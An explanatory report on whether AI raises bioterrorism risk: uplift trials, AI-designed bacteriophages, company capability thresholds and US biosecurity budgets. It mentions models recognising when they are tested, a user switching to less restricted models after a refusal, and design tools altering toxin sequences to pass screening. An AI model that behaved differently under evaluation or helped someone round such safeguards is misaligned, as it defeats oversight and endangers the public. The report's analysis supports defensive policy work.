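# Public biosecurity spending as a response to AI-enabled bioterrorism, and its place in AI policy

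## Biosecurity measures and how AI could help an attacker

Biosecurity means measures that prevent, detect or limit harm from biological agents such as viruses, bacteria and toxins, especially when someone deliberately misuses them. Governments fund much of it, such as vaccine stockpiles, disease surveillance and secure laboratories. Advances in AI give them another reason to spend. Chatbots can now answer specialist questions in virology, specialised models can design proteins and even some whole genomes, and a person planning an attack might try to use either. In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million of public money, to detect biological threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments, according to the government text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain: Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*. In Atlantic Council's *AI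 is the next major biodefense tech priority*, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a privately funded US panel of former senior policymakers, called for investment in surveillance, medicines and the tracing of attacks. The policy question is whether public spending on biosecurity is an adequate response if AI makes biological attacks easier.

Biological attack is one of many concerns about AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three kinds. Malicious use covers using AI to cause harm, from fraud and cyberattacks to weapons. Malfunctions include everyday unreliability and loss of control, the risk that AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend and people cannot correct or stop them. Systemic risks are the economic and social harms of wide adoption,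 such as lost jobs or a weakening of people's own judgement. Biosecurity spending addresses only part of the malicious use risk, and people disagree about how it should rank against work on loss of control.

### What the terms cover

People in this field use "biosecurity" loosely, which affects how they read budgets. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) uses the term mainly for preventing the deliberate or unauthorised creation, acquisition or release of harmful agents, and keeps "biosafety" for accidents in legitimate research. Locking a freezer against thieves is therefore biosecurity, while using a sealed cabinet to protect a laboratory worker is biosafety. Georgetown University's *Deliberate Biological Event Glossary* defines biosecurity much more broadly, as any process that makes a biological agent less likely to harm people, animals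 or plants, which would include much ordinary disease control.

"Biodefense" usually means the part of biosecurity aimed at deliberate attack, which defence and health agencies often run jointly. The official American definition is broader. The *National Biodefense Strategy and Implementation Plan* (2022) applies the word to action against biological threats of any origin, including natural and accidental ones. *Frequently Asked Questions* from ASPR, the US agency for health emergencies, lists biosafety and biosecurity as components of biodefense, reversing the usual relationship. An American budget line for biodefense may therefore include work on natural outbreaks, so its size alone doesn't show how much is spent on countering terrorism.

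Pandemic preparedness is readiness for any large outbreak, whatever its cause. It overlaps heavily with biodefense because sequencing laboratories and vaccine factories work the same way whether a virus spread from an animal or was released by a terrorist. The overlap is incomplete, since ASPR notes that the biodefense strategy covers subjects such as counterproliferation (stopping the spread of weapons) that the government's 2021 pandemic plan leaves out. Because the two share equipment, preparedness spending can be worth the money in a natural pandemic even if no AI-enabled attack ever comes. The sharing also makes it hard to say how much of the spending is a response to AI.

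AI-enabled bioterrorism is a deliberate biological attack by a non-state actor who had AI's help in planning, designing or producing it. The size of that help is called uplift, meaning how much better someone does at a task with AI than with the other resources they would have had, such as a search engine, a textbook or a knowledgeable friend.

### The stages of an attack

Broadly, an attacker has to form the intent, plan, obtain materials, produce the agent and release it. Failure at any stage ends the attempt or reduces its scale. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, mainly distinguishes between a first phase of planning and design and a second phase of physical execution. This distinction is useful for thinking about AI because software helps most directly with the first phase.

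Bengio and colleagues conclude that general-purpose AI systems, such as chatbots, can gather and interpret scattered information, tailor it to a user's circumstances and help work out why a laboratory procedure failed. Some of this help involves tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people normally learn only by working in a lab. In one study they cite, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of the experts on a test of troubleshooting virology protocols. However, they also report that some experts think novices are still held back by the need to obtain equipment and regulated materials and to carry out complex procedures. They describe the evidence of real-world uplift up to late 2025 as mixed.

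The risk is hard to assess partly because law, treaties and ordinary prudence stop researchers from running the decisive experiment of asking volunteers to make a weapon. Researchers set harmless substitute tasks instead and argue about how well the results carry over. Governments classify much of the other evidence. This is why several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 without having shown that the models were dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that the companies acted because they could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help.

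AI agents carry out tasks of many steps and use other software, so they can do some of the work as well as help plan it. An agent can run specialised biology software for someone who could not operate it themselves, and in some laboratories agents already direct robotic equipment. Chan and colleagues point out that a model with tools and a planning system around it can do more than the model alone, so a safety test of the model alone may miss what the whole system can do. There is little research so far on how much easier agents make things for an unskilled person.

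Biological design tools are a different kind of AI model, trained on biological data such as protein structures or DNA sequences to predict or propose proteins, genes or genomes. Any help they give an attacker comes at the design stage, and mainly benefits one who already knows what to ask for. The tools have improved quickly. In spring 2025, the US National Academies reported that no available tool could design a new virus (Homeland Security Newswire, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*). In August 2026, *Science* published work by Samuel King and colleagues in which AI-designed genomes yielded 16 functional viruses (Homeland Security Newswire, *Our Picks*). All 16 infect bacteria, not people.

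Those viruses are still far from anything that could cause a human pandemic. Chan and colleagues treat predicting a protein's function, designing a protein, generating a genome and constructing a living organism with hazardous properties as separate achievements, and success at one does not imply success at the next. To be dangerous, a novel agent would also need some combination of traits such as efficient spread and an ability to escape immunity. As of September 2026, Chan and colleagues knew of no published study that had taken a new human pathogen from AI design through to laboratory validation.

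Researchers have not settled which attackers gain most from AI. According to Chan and colleagues, a lone actor gets information and help with troubleshooting but is still held back by the physical work, while an organised group can pool its members' skills and turn better information into actual capacity. Insiders, such as laboratory staff, are already past many of the checks. States are already highly capable, so their relative gain is small, though a small improvement to a large programme may matter more in absolute terms. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether AI mainly makes trained people faster or enables people who previously had no prospect of success. The answer matters for spending because measures that would stop a novice may do little to slow a professional.

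### Four groups of measures

Model safeguards are limits on the AI system itself: refusals, filters that catch misuse, restricted access, and the removal of sensitive material from training data. They are meant to hinder the planning and design of an attack. Developers build and pay for most of them, although governments can require or test them. They fit chatbots better than design tools. A chatbot receives a request in words and can decline it, whereas a model that takes in a DNA sequence has no notion of intent to act on, according to Chan and colleagues. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. They also cite a study that judged 23% of the highest-performing tools to have high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those high-risk tools were fully open source. Once anyone can download a model, its developer can no longer monitor its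 use or withdraw access.

The second group of measures controls materials. It includes security at laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and, most prominently in the AI debate, synthesis screening. Companies that screen check orders for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, before making or shipping anything. Synthesis turns a computer design into a physical molecule, so screening can work regardless of which AI model, if any, produced the design. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that requires everyone who receives federal money for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA, and the desktop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), the duties fall on suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on the developers of AI models.

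The third measure is detection. Police, intelligence services or an AI company sometimes notice suspicious preparation before an attack, but most public money for detection goes to noticing an outbreak after release. Doctors' reports and hospital laboratories do this for known diseases. Metagenomic surveillance, which sequences all the genetic material in a sample such as wastewater, can also pick up pathogens nobody was looking for, which makes it the natural candidate for detecting an engineered agent. Early detection gives responders extra days or weeks to act, so its value depends on having a response ready.

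That response is the fourth group, protection and treatment. It includes medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and diagnostics), masks and cleaner indoor air. All of them act after a pathogen is released, by reducing how many people catch the disease or die of it. Bengio and colleagues include lower indoor transmission and broad-spectrum antivirals, which work against many viruses, among the mitigations that can probably reduce biological risk whether or not AI contributed to it. The main attraction of this group is that its measures don't depend on the cause of the threat, but this also leads to the complaint that spending on them leaves the AI systems unchanged.

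Analysts mostly want all four. Steph Guerra of RAND (2026), a US policy research institute, argues that no single layer is fully reliable, but that several together make every stage of an attack harder. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), the nine measures in RAND's August 2026 report cover managing information, disrupting access to materials, detecting misuse and deterring attackers. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) likewise combines filters on design tools with enforcement of existing controls on materials and better surveillance. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic proposed that governments adopt both obligations on developers and measures for "societal resilience", meaning preparing society to withstand threats that get through. Analysts disagree about how much emphasis each kind of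 measure should get and who should pay.

### Why detection and treatment need public money

In economics, a public good is something nobody can be excluded from and that one person can use without leaving less for others. An early warning of an outbreak from testing a city's wastewater is close to a pure public good. It protects residents whether or not they paid for it, so each has a reason to let the others pay, and a company selling the warning by subscription would attract few subscribers.

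A dose of vaccine is different, since only one person can use it. But the market neglects the readiness to make doses, such as idle factory capacity or a drug tested against a disease that nobody has yet. Demand for these comes all at once or never, and a firm that invested in them could reasonably expect governments to hold the price down in an emergency. A vaccinated person also protects people nearby, who pay nothing for that protection. For these reasons, private spending will be lower than the benefit to everyone would justify.

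Governments also underspend on biosecurity, for related reasons. The *National Biodefense Strategy and Implementation Plan* describes a "financing cycle of panic and neglect", in which funding rises after an outbreak and falls as people forget it. It also notes that an outbreak anywhere can threaten everyone, which gives each country a motive to rely on its neighbours' surveillance.

Model safeguards and synthesis screening have the same flaw in a milder form. The firm that screens its orders bears the cost, while the public gets the benefit. But a government can identify the sellers and impose a rule on them instead of buying the protection itself. Some sellers would welcome the rule, and careful ones have an interest in seeing it bind their less careful competitors. The Congressional Research Service describes a 2026 open letter to Congress that asked for mandatory screening and whose signatories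 included members of the DNA synthesis industry.

### Expected deaths

A simple formula puts the four groups on one scale:

expected deaths per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × average deaths per success

Model safeguards and control of materials mostly reduce the chance that an attack succeeds, while detection and treatment mostly reduce the number of deaths if it does. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

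| Invented case | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Deaths per success | Expected deaths a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 2 | 1% | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Half the chance of success | 2 | 0.5% | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 40% fewer deaths per success | 2 | 1% | 600,000 | 12,000 |
| Both measures | 2 | 0.5% | 600,000 | 6,000 |
| AI doubles attempts and chance of success, no measures | 4 | 2% | 1,000,000 | 80,000 |
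| The same, with both measures | 4 | 1% | 600,000 | 24,000 |

Because the terms multiply, each measure's value depends on how well the others work. The 40% cut in deaths saves 8,000 lives a year on its own, but only 4,000 once the chance of success has halved. Someone who doubts that safeguards on AI models will hold should therefore value vaccines and surveillance more highly. If AI raises the number of attempts and their chance of success, the same 40% cut saves 32,000 lives, which is a reason to use biosecurity as a response to AI even though it does nothing to the AI itself. But with both measures in place, expected deaths are still higher than they were before AI made attacks easier (last row), which is a reason not to rely on biosecurity alone.

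An average also hides how unevenly deaths would be spread over time. In the starting case, an attack succeeds on average once in fifty years and kills a million people, so most years have no deaths. The toll from a successful attack could be far higher. The institute's report concentrates on events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, which killed about 7 million people by the confirmed count that RAND uses. At 70 million deaths per success, the same two attempts a year and 1% chance of success would give 1.4 million expected deaths a year.

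The terms also depend on each other. Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* is named for the idea that a well-prepared country is a less tempting target. If that is right, spending on treatment would reduce attempts as well as deaths. This assumes that attackers want mass casualties and weigh their odds of success, though some would settle for causing panic. But if AI helped someone produce an agent that existing vaccines do not cover, stockpiles would achieve less than the 40% in the table, and the speed of making new countermeasures would matter more.

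*Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a "high-return, low-cost" biodefense policy. The cost can be known, but the return depends on three numbers that nobody has measured for AI-enabled attacks. Controlled trials of uplift, meaning how much AI helps an attacker, bear on only one of them, the chance that an attack succeeds.

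## Experiments on whether AI helps people make biological weapons

Researchers began with the planning stage, which they could study without dangerous materials. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a red-team exercise for RAND, in which experts played the attackers. According to RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), the teams posed as malicious non-state groups and planned an attack within a realistic scenario. Some had only the internet, and others also had a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots. There were 15 teams of three (Walsh, 2024). According to AI CERTs, a certification company, the exercise used four scenarios and two models, each team had up to 80 hours, and judges scored the plans for viability on a nine-point scale. Plans made with AI scored 0.22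 points lower on average than those made without it. RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack.

With fifteen groups spread over four scenarios and three conditions, each combination had about one group, so a single unusually strong or weak team could easily move an average by more than 0.22 points. Walsh argued that the study was too limited for its result to be conclusive. The exercise also required only a written plan, which nobody had to carry out. The 2024 result is now mainly of historical interest. A year later, RAND's own *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. In December 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools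 could enable bioterrorism*.

### A randomised trial in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do the physical work needed to follow a protocol. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 sessions of four hours. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, while the other 76 had the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, so refusals should not explain the result.

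Participants worked alone on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The virus was a harmless one that biologists use to carry genes into cells. The middle three tasks formed the "core sequence", a model of how a laboratory builds a virus from its genetic code. Staff taught participants safety but not laboratory technique. Each participant received a goal and an inventory that included irrelevant materials, and could make unlimited attempts. The people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

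Such trials are rare because they are slow. METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation that employs one of the trial's co-authors, puts the cost at $1.9 million. That is similar to the cost of building a leading biology benchmark, but the trial also took four people more than a year.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio of success rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Core sequence completed | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
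| Cell culture, all participants | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The first row gives the main result. One fewer person finished the core sequence with AI than without it, a difference far too small to be meaningful. The interval around this result is so wide that the data are consistent with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. There were nine successes in total, and two more in the AI group would have put it ahead.

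Cell culture was the one task where AI seems to have helped. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. The evidence for a higher success rate is weaker. If AI had no effect, a gap in the AI group's favour at least as large as the one observed among all participants would occur about 6% of the time. The figure falls to 2.5% among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, but leaving out the dropouts weakens the protection against bias that random assignment gives. Hong and colleagues also ran tests on several tasks, which makes it more likely that at least one would show a gap by chance.

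They also broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the AI group reached all but one, the last step of DNA assembly. After seeing how few people had finished, they chose to pool all the tasks in a statistical model. This gave the 1.42 in the table, with an 85.5% probability that the true effect on a typical task is positive. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, describes a positive trend that is not statistically significant. That seems fair, because it would be too strong to conclude either that AI helped or that it gave no help.

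The trial was too small to answer its question because the work was much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. The forecasters whom Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also guessed far too high. At the actual completion rates, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

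The experiment also differed from a real attempt, which would be harder in some ways and easier in others. Participants received a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to find, and they never had to join the separate tasks into one project. But they had only 156 hours, while a determined person could spend years, and they could not study at home or ask anyone for help.

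### Why the AI group did no better

Some people took the trial as evidence that tacit knowledge matters. On this view, a chatbot can tell a beginner what to do, but the beginner lacks the manual skill to do it. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, written for RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked this by reading the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

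They concentrated on a part of the DNA task that needs no manual skill, in which participants had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17 and a suitable way of joining them. Sixty people in the AI group requested materials, but only 12 made the correct product. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. The original analysis had made the failures look like problems with manual lab work, because it counted 56 of the 60 as having requested the right materials. Many of those 56 had asked for several pieces, with the right ones among them.

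So only 29 people carried out an experiment that could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, or 41%, roughly double the 21% implied by the original count. Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as an upper limit, since those who chose wrongly might have failed in the lab anyway. People who chose well may also have been more careful workers. But even a success rate somewhat below 41% would be high for beginners without a teacher, and much of the failure came from bad advice before the lab work began.

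The models often supplied that advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that they would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Hong and colleagues had also seen a sign of this in the AI group's first requests for materials, which came sooner than the internet group's but were correct no more often. A novice can't easily spot a wrong answer, and heavier users of the models did no better at cell culture than light users. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to rate the models as less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

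The cell culture result also counts against the idea that lack of hands-on training is the main obstacle. Cell culture requires sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, and the researchers had expected beginners to find it difficult, but more than half of the people without AI succeeded. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, explain this by distinguishing three kinds of skill that are usually treated as one. By their estimate, a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to run a whole protocol in order takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, so a country can't rely on attackers' inexperience for long.

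Jia and colleagues also work at SecureBio, which has long had an interest in showing that the risk is serious, and they based their time estimates on their own laboratory experience. The trial supports their estimates for cell culture but gives less support for the other steps. Producing the virus remained hard for nearly everyone in both groups, and nobody has done a similar count for that step to distinguish failures caused by bad choices from those caused by poor execution.

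### Newer models

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, and that they handle vague or badly written questions much better. This matters more than a general rise in test scores because those mistakes contributed to many of the failed attempts. Those 31 people might still have failed with better advice, but the trial is weak evidence about how much more accurate models would help.

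Findings about language models generally go out of date quickly. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited claims on 20 models released up to September 2026. They found that 44% of the effects had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened. Most of the effects that disappeared were failures that newer models no longer show. The claims covered topics such as arithmetic and invented references, which are simpler than a chatbot's effect on a person in a laboratory. Still, one would expect a null result caused partly by model errors to go out of date.

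In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). A critical commentary, *Novice Uplift?*, points out that accuracy rose from 5% to 17%, so most answers were still wrong. That is a large improvement, but 17% is poor for an attacker who has to get many steps right in a row.

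People in these studies also fell well short of what the models could do alone. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, novices with AI scored 28%, according to Hindustan Times. That beat the 22% average of expert virologists, but recent models alone scored between 55% and 61%. Hong and colleagues also saw participants underuse the models, with 40% of the AI group never showing a model a photograph of their work.

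AI agents could recover some of that loss, since they depend less on the user asking skilful questions. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a language model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot to carry out a routine DNA assembly. The model's first drafts contained coding errors, which it fixed after seeing the error message, and all three physical runs produced the correct DNA. Three runs of one standard procedure are very little evidence, but the human novices had mostly failed at this kind of task. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a set of 100 tasks on reading the messy results of ordinary experiments. It reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol but still has weaknesses.

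No one has repeated the laboratory trial with the models of late 2026. Rodriguez and colleagues, writing in November, expect that future studies could find more uplift. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate or extending it to models with added tools. The most one can say with confidence is that in mid-2025 AI did not turn beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks.

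### Novices or skilled attackers

Testing novices reflects one view of the danger. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worries that AI will lend intelligence to "malicious (but otherwise average) people", of whom there may be many. If so, experiments should measure how much AI helps an average person. But most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated actors. A disgruntled virologist with AI is more likely to succeed than a novice with AI, even if AI helps the virologist less.

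AI probably helps trained people more than novices, at least for now. Experts ask precise questions and throw out bad answers, so the kind of errors that misled the novices do experts little harm. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason their result differs from reports of AI speeding up professional scientists' work. In early 2026, company tests described by Transformer similarly found that models helped experts work faster but often confused beginners. However, the large public trials have recruited novices, and nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial with, say, biology graduates who have never worked with viruses.

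In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, gives examples of attackers who fall between lone beginners and state programmes. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried to set up biological weapons programmes. They had an organisation and the will to kill, but they failed partly through elementary mistakes, such as working with a vaccine strain of a pathogen instead of a virulent one. Moulange thinks AI could now help a group avoid some of the mistakes on the public record. Such groups would benefit from advice that a state programme doesn't need and a lone beginner couldn't use. A trial in which untrained students work alone provides almost no evidence about them.

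Steph Batalis of CSET told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, too few to tell whether a lack of knowledge was what held people back. Batalis also notes that having the skills doesn't mean wanting to use them. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet attacks remain extremely rare, which suggests that intent is rarer than skill. This is somewhat reassuring about people who already have the skills, but less so about groups like Aum Shinrikyo, which had the intent but lacked competence.

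Reported cases of actual use also involve trained people. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of its Claude models could support weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes five cases involving individual scientists and state-backed research groups. In one, a user at a military research institute asked for help with a grant application for work to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily, and turned to less restricted models after Claude refused.

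None of the five cases was terrorism, and some may have been legitimate research, since vaccine work uses many of the same methods. Companies are also more likely to notice a user with a military affiliation and a technical vocabulary than an amateur asking clumsy questions, so these cases don't show that amateurs aren't trying. Anthropic's statement about its own models is more informative. The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, and that it could no longer give that assurance for current ones.

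### Viruses designed with AI

Samuel King and colleagues created 16 viruses that infect bacteria (bacteriophages) using biological design tools, which a skilled attacker might also use. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the team, from Stanford University and the Arc Institute, used Evo 1 and Evo 2, genome language models that learn patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. Moulange explains that the researchers trained the models further on roughly 15,000 bacteriophage genomes, gave them the beginning of a known genome and had them write the rest. They then made the candidates in the laboratory, where the working ones infected and killed *E. coli*.

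The most unusual of the new genomes differed by about 7% from any known natural genome, and according to Moulange, some of the viruses outperformed the best natural ones. So AI can design a complete working genome, which no one had shown before, and can sometimes improve on evolution at a narrow task.

Designing a virus that infects people would be much harder. The model learned from thousands of closely related genomes and started from a real one, and even its most novel design shared more than 90% of its sequence with known viruses. The researchers could also test each design safely by adding it to a dish of bacteria and seeing whether they died, so it was practical to try many candidates and keep the few that worked. Tests on cells in a dish can't show whether a virus could escape immunity and spread from person to person, and computer scores are a poor substitute. Moulange considers the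 work a step change, but still describes it as going beyond nature in a very narrow part of biology. Other researchers have used design tools to alter toxin sequences so that some orders passed screening, but a toxin consists of one or two proteins and cannot spread between people.

The experiment weakens an older argument that biology is too complicated for AI to design anything that replicates. It is unknown how quickly the method could extend to other viruses.

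### Company thresholds and outside reviews

AI companies have to decide how to release a model before this evidence is complete, and they use thresholds to do it. A company defines a dangerous level of ability, tests each new model against it, and applies stronger safeguards if the model reaches that level or if the company can't rule out that it has. Anthropic first applied its stronger protections in 2025, to Claude Opus 4, as a precaution. Transformer reports that in December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm.

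Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain known weapons and use them. The higher one concerns novel weapons. According to the outside reviewers at MCNAIR, Anthropic assesses it by whether a model can replace expert researchers or substantially speed them up. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats that model as reaching the lower threshold. In November, the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, a stronger model, had not crossed the higher one.

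Anthropic now applies the lower threshold as a precaution, which makes it hard to compare with the results of the laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues found no clear uplift for novices, while Anthropic treats its models as able to provide it. These positions are compatible because the trial used older models and couldn't rule out a large effect, and a company that waits for proof of harm will act too late. But a crossed threshold doesn't measure how much more likely an attack has become.

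Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that the model had probably not crossed the higher threshold, but doubted that tests for it would reveal a sudden jump in advance. MCNAIR's review of the previous version, Mythos 5.1, found that the newest automated test for this threshold dated from May 2026. Its reviewers asked Anthropic to develop new tests with outside organisations, run more evaluations with human participants and commission independent risk assessments. Verdicts are also harder to compare over time because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) changed the definition of the higher threshold. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, as Transformer notes, so a good score is less reassuring.

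Outside reviews partly address the problem of companies assessing their own models. Andrew Liu of SecureBio reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. SecureBio calls the review the first of its kind, according to Homeland Security Newswire. It matters mainly because of the access Liu was given. Companies have good reasons to withhold the details of biological tests from the public, so an outsider can check the conclusion only if the company shows them what it has removed. Reviewers with such access can still be critical. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR's reviewers, who also saw non-public material, judged that a different section of the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The company still chooses its reviewers, and it can release a model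 whatever they conclude.

Reaching a threshold also protects people only if the safeguards are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The company thought a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its contractors before April and used the unfiltered models. A search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

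### Which attackers and stages to plan for

The safest lesson of the laboratory trial for defence spending is that production is still difficult, since 144 of 153 people with free materials and a working laboratory did not complete the core sequence. But many in the AI group failed because of mistakes that newer models avoid, so a budget that counts on attackers failing at this stage relies on an obstacle that is probably shrinking. The trial's upper estimate is that AI multiplies the chance of completing the core sequence by 2.62, more than the doubling in the earlier hypothetical example of expected deaths. This estimate covers only one stage under artificial conditions, but it means the trial's results don't justify dismissing a doubling as alarmist.

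Controlling access to materials deserves public funding because better advice from a chatbot doesn't supply them. The trial couldn't test this barrier, since the researchers gave participants everything that an unaided beginner would struggle to buy. Controls are most useful against novices and small groups with no scientific standing. They do less against a trained person who works at a real laboratory and has an ordinary account with suppliers. Many experts fear this kind of attacker most, and the experiments have hardly studied them. Police or colleagues may notice such a person in time. If they don't, the only remaining defenses are detection and treatment after the release.

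The evidence also favours preparing for known pathogens before invented ones, because Anthropic's models have reached the threshold for the former but not the latter. The designed bacteriophages don't change that. Planners who accept this would spend most of the treatment budget on treatments for agents that scientists already understand, and a smaller share on the ability to develop a vaccine quickly against something new. The balance could shift within a few years, and factories and surveillance networks take years to build. The research is weaker on how an agent would be released. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that evaluators understand the operational side of an attack less well than laboratory work. Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 attack with sarin, a chemical weapon, killed far fewer people than it might have because the group handled the release badly, but no experiment supports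 planning on other attackers repeating that failure.

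## What governments spend on biosecurity

The United States buys vaccines and drugs against biological threats through a chain of accounts, roughly one for each stage of a product's life. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) fund the early science. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) then pays companies to run large trials and set up manufacturing, an expensive stage at which the developer of a drug with no commercial market would usually run out of money. Project BioShield, which Congress created in 2004, buys the product and can commit to doing so before regulators have approved it. The Strategic National Stockpile stores what the government has bought, replaces it when it expires and ships it in an emergency. ASPR, the health-emergencies agency, runs all of these except the NIH.

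In fiscal 2024 Congress gave BARDA about $1 billion, Project BioShield about $825 million and the stockpile about $980 million, for a total of nearly $3 billion. It has changed those amounts only slightly since. The Defense Department requested $1.61 billion in fiscal 2026 for its separate programme to protect troops against chemical and biological weapons.

Other money pays for people and planning. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gives emergency preparedness grants to state and local health departments, which use them to employ epidemiologists, run laboratories and rehearse for emergencies. *Biodefense Blind Spot* (Nabi, 2026) puts these grants at $735 million in fiscal 2024. It puts the agency's genomic surveillance, which sequences samples from patients to track variants of known pathogens, at more than $500 million. ASPR's Hospital Preparedness Program helps hospitals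 prepare for a sudden rush of patients.

Project BioShield's reserve fund can pay only for countermeasures against agents that the Department of Homeland Security has formally found to threaten national security, according to rebuilding.tech's *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats*. Anthrax and smallpox have received this finding, called a "material threat determination". The restriction keeps the money on deliberate attack and suits the present evidence, which points to known agents as the likelier danger, but it also prevents the fund from preparing for agents without a determination. The paper proposes that Congress lift the restriction and that ASPR regularly look for equipment that works against any pathogen.

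### Fiscal 2026 and fiscal 2027

President Trump signed the fiscal 2026 law that funds the health department on 3 February 2026, four months after the fiscal year began on 1 October 2025. The law provided $194.9 billion for labour, health and education programmes together, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Status of FY2026 Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education Appropriations* (2026). The health department received nearly $115 billion in annual funding, about the same as the year before and 38% more than Trump had requested, according to Federal Budget IQ's *Final and Steady FY26 Health and Human Services Funding Outlook*.

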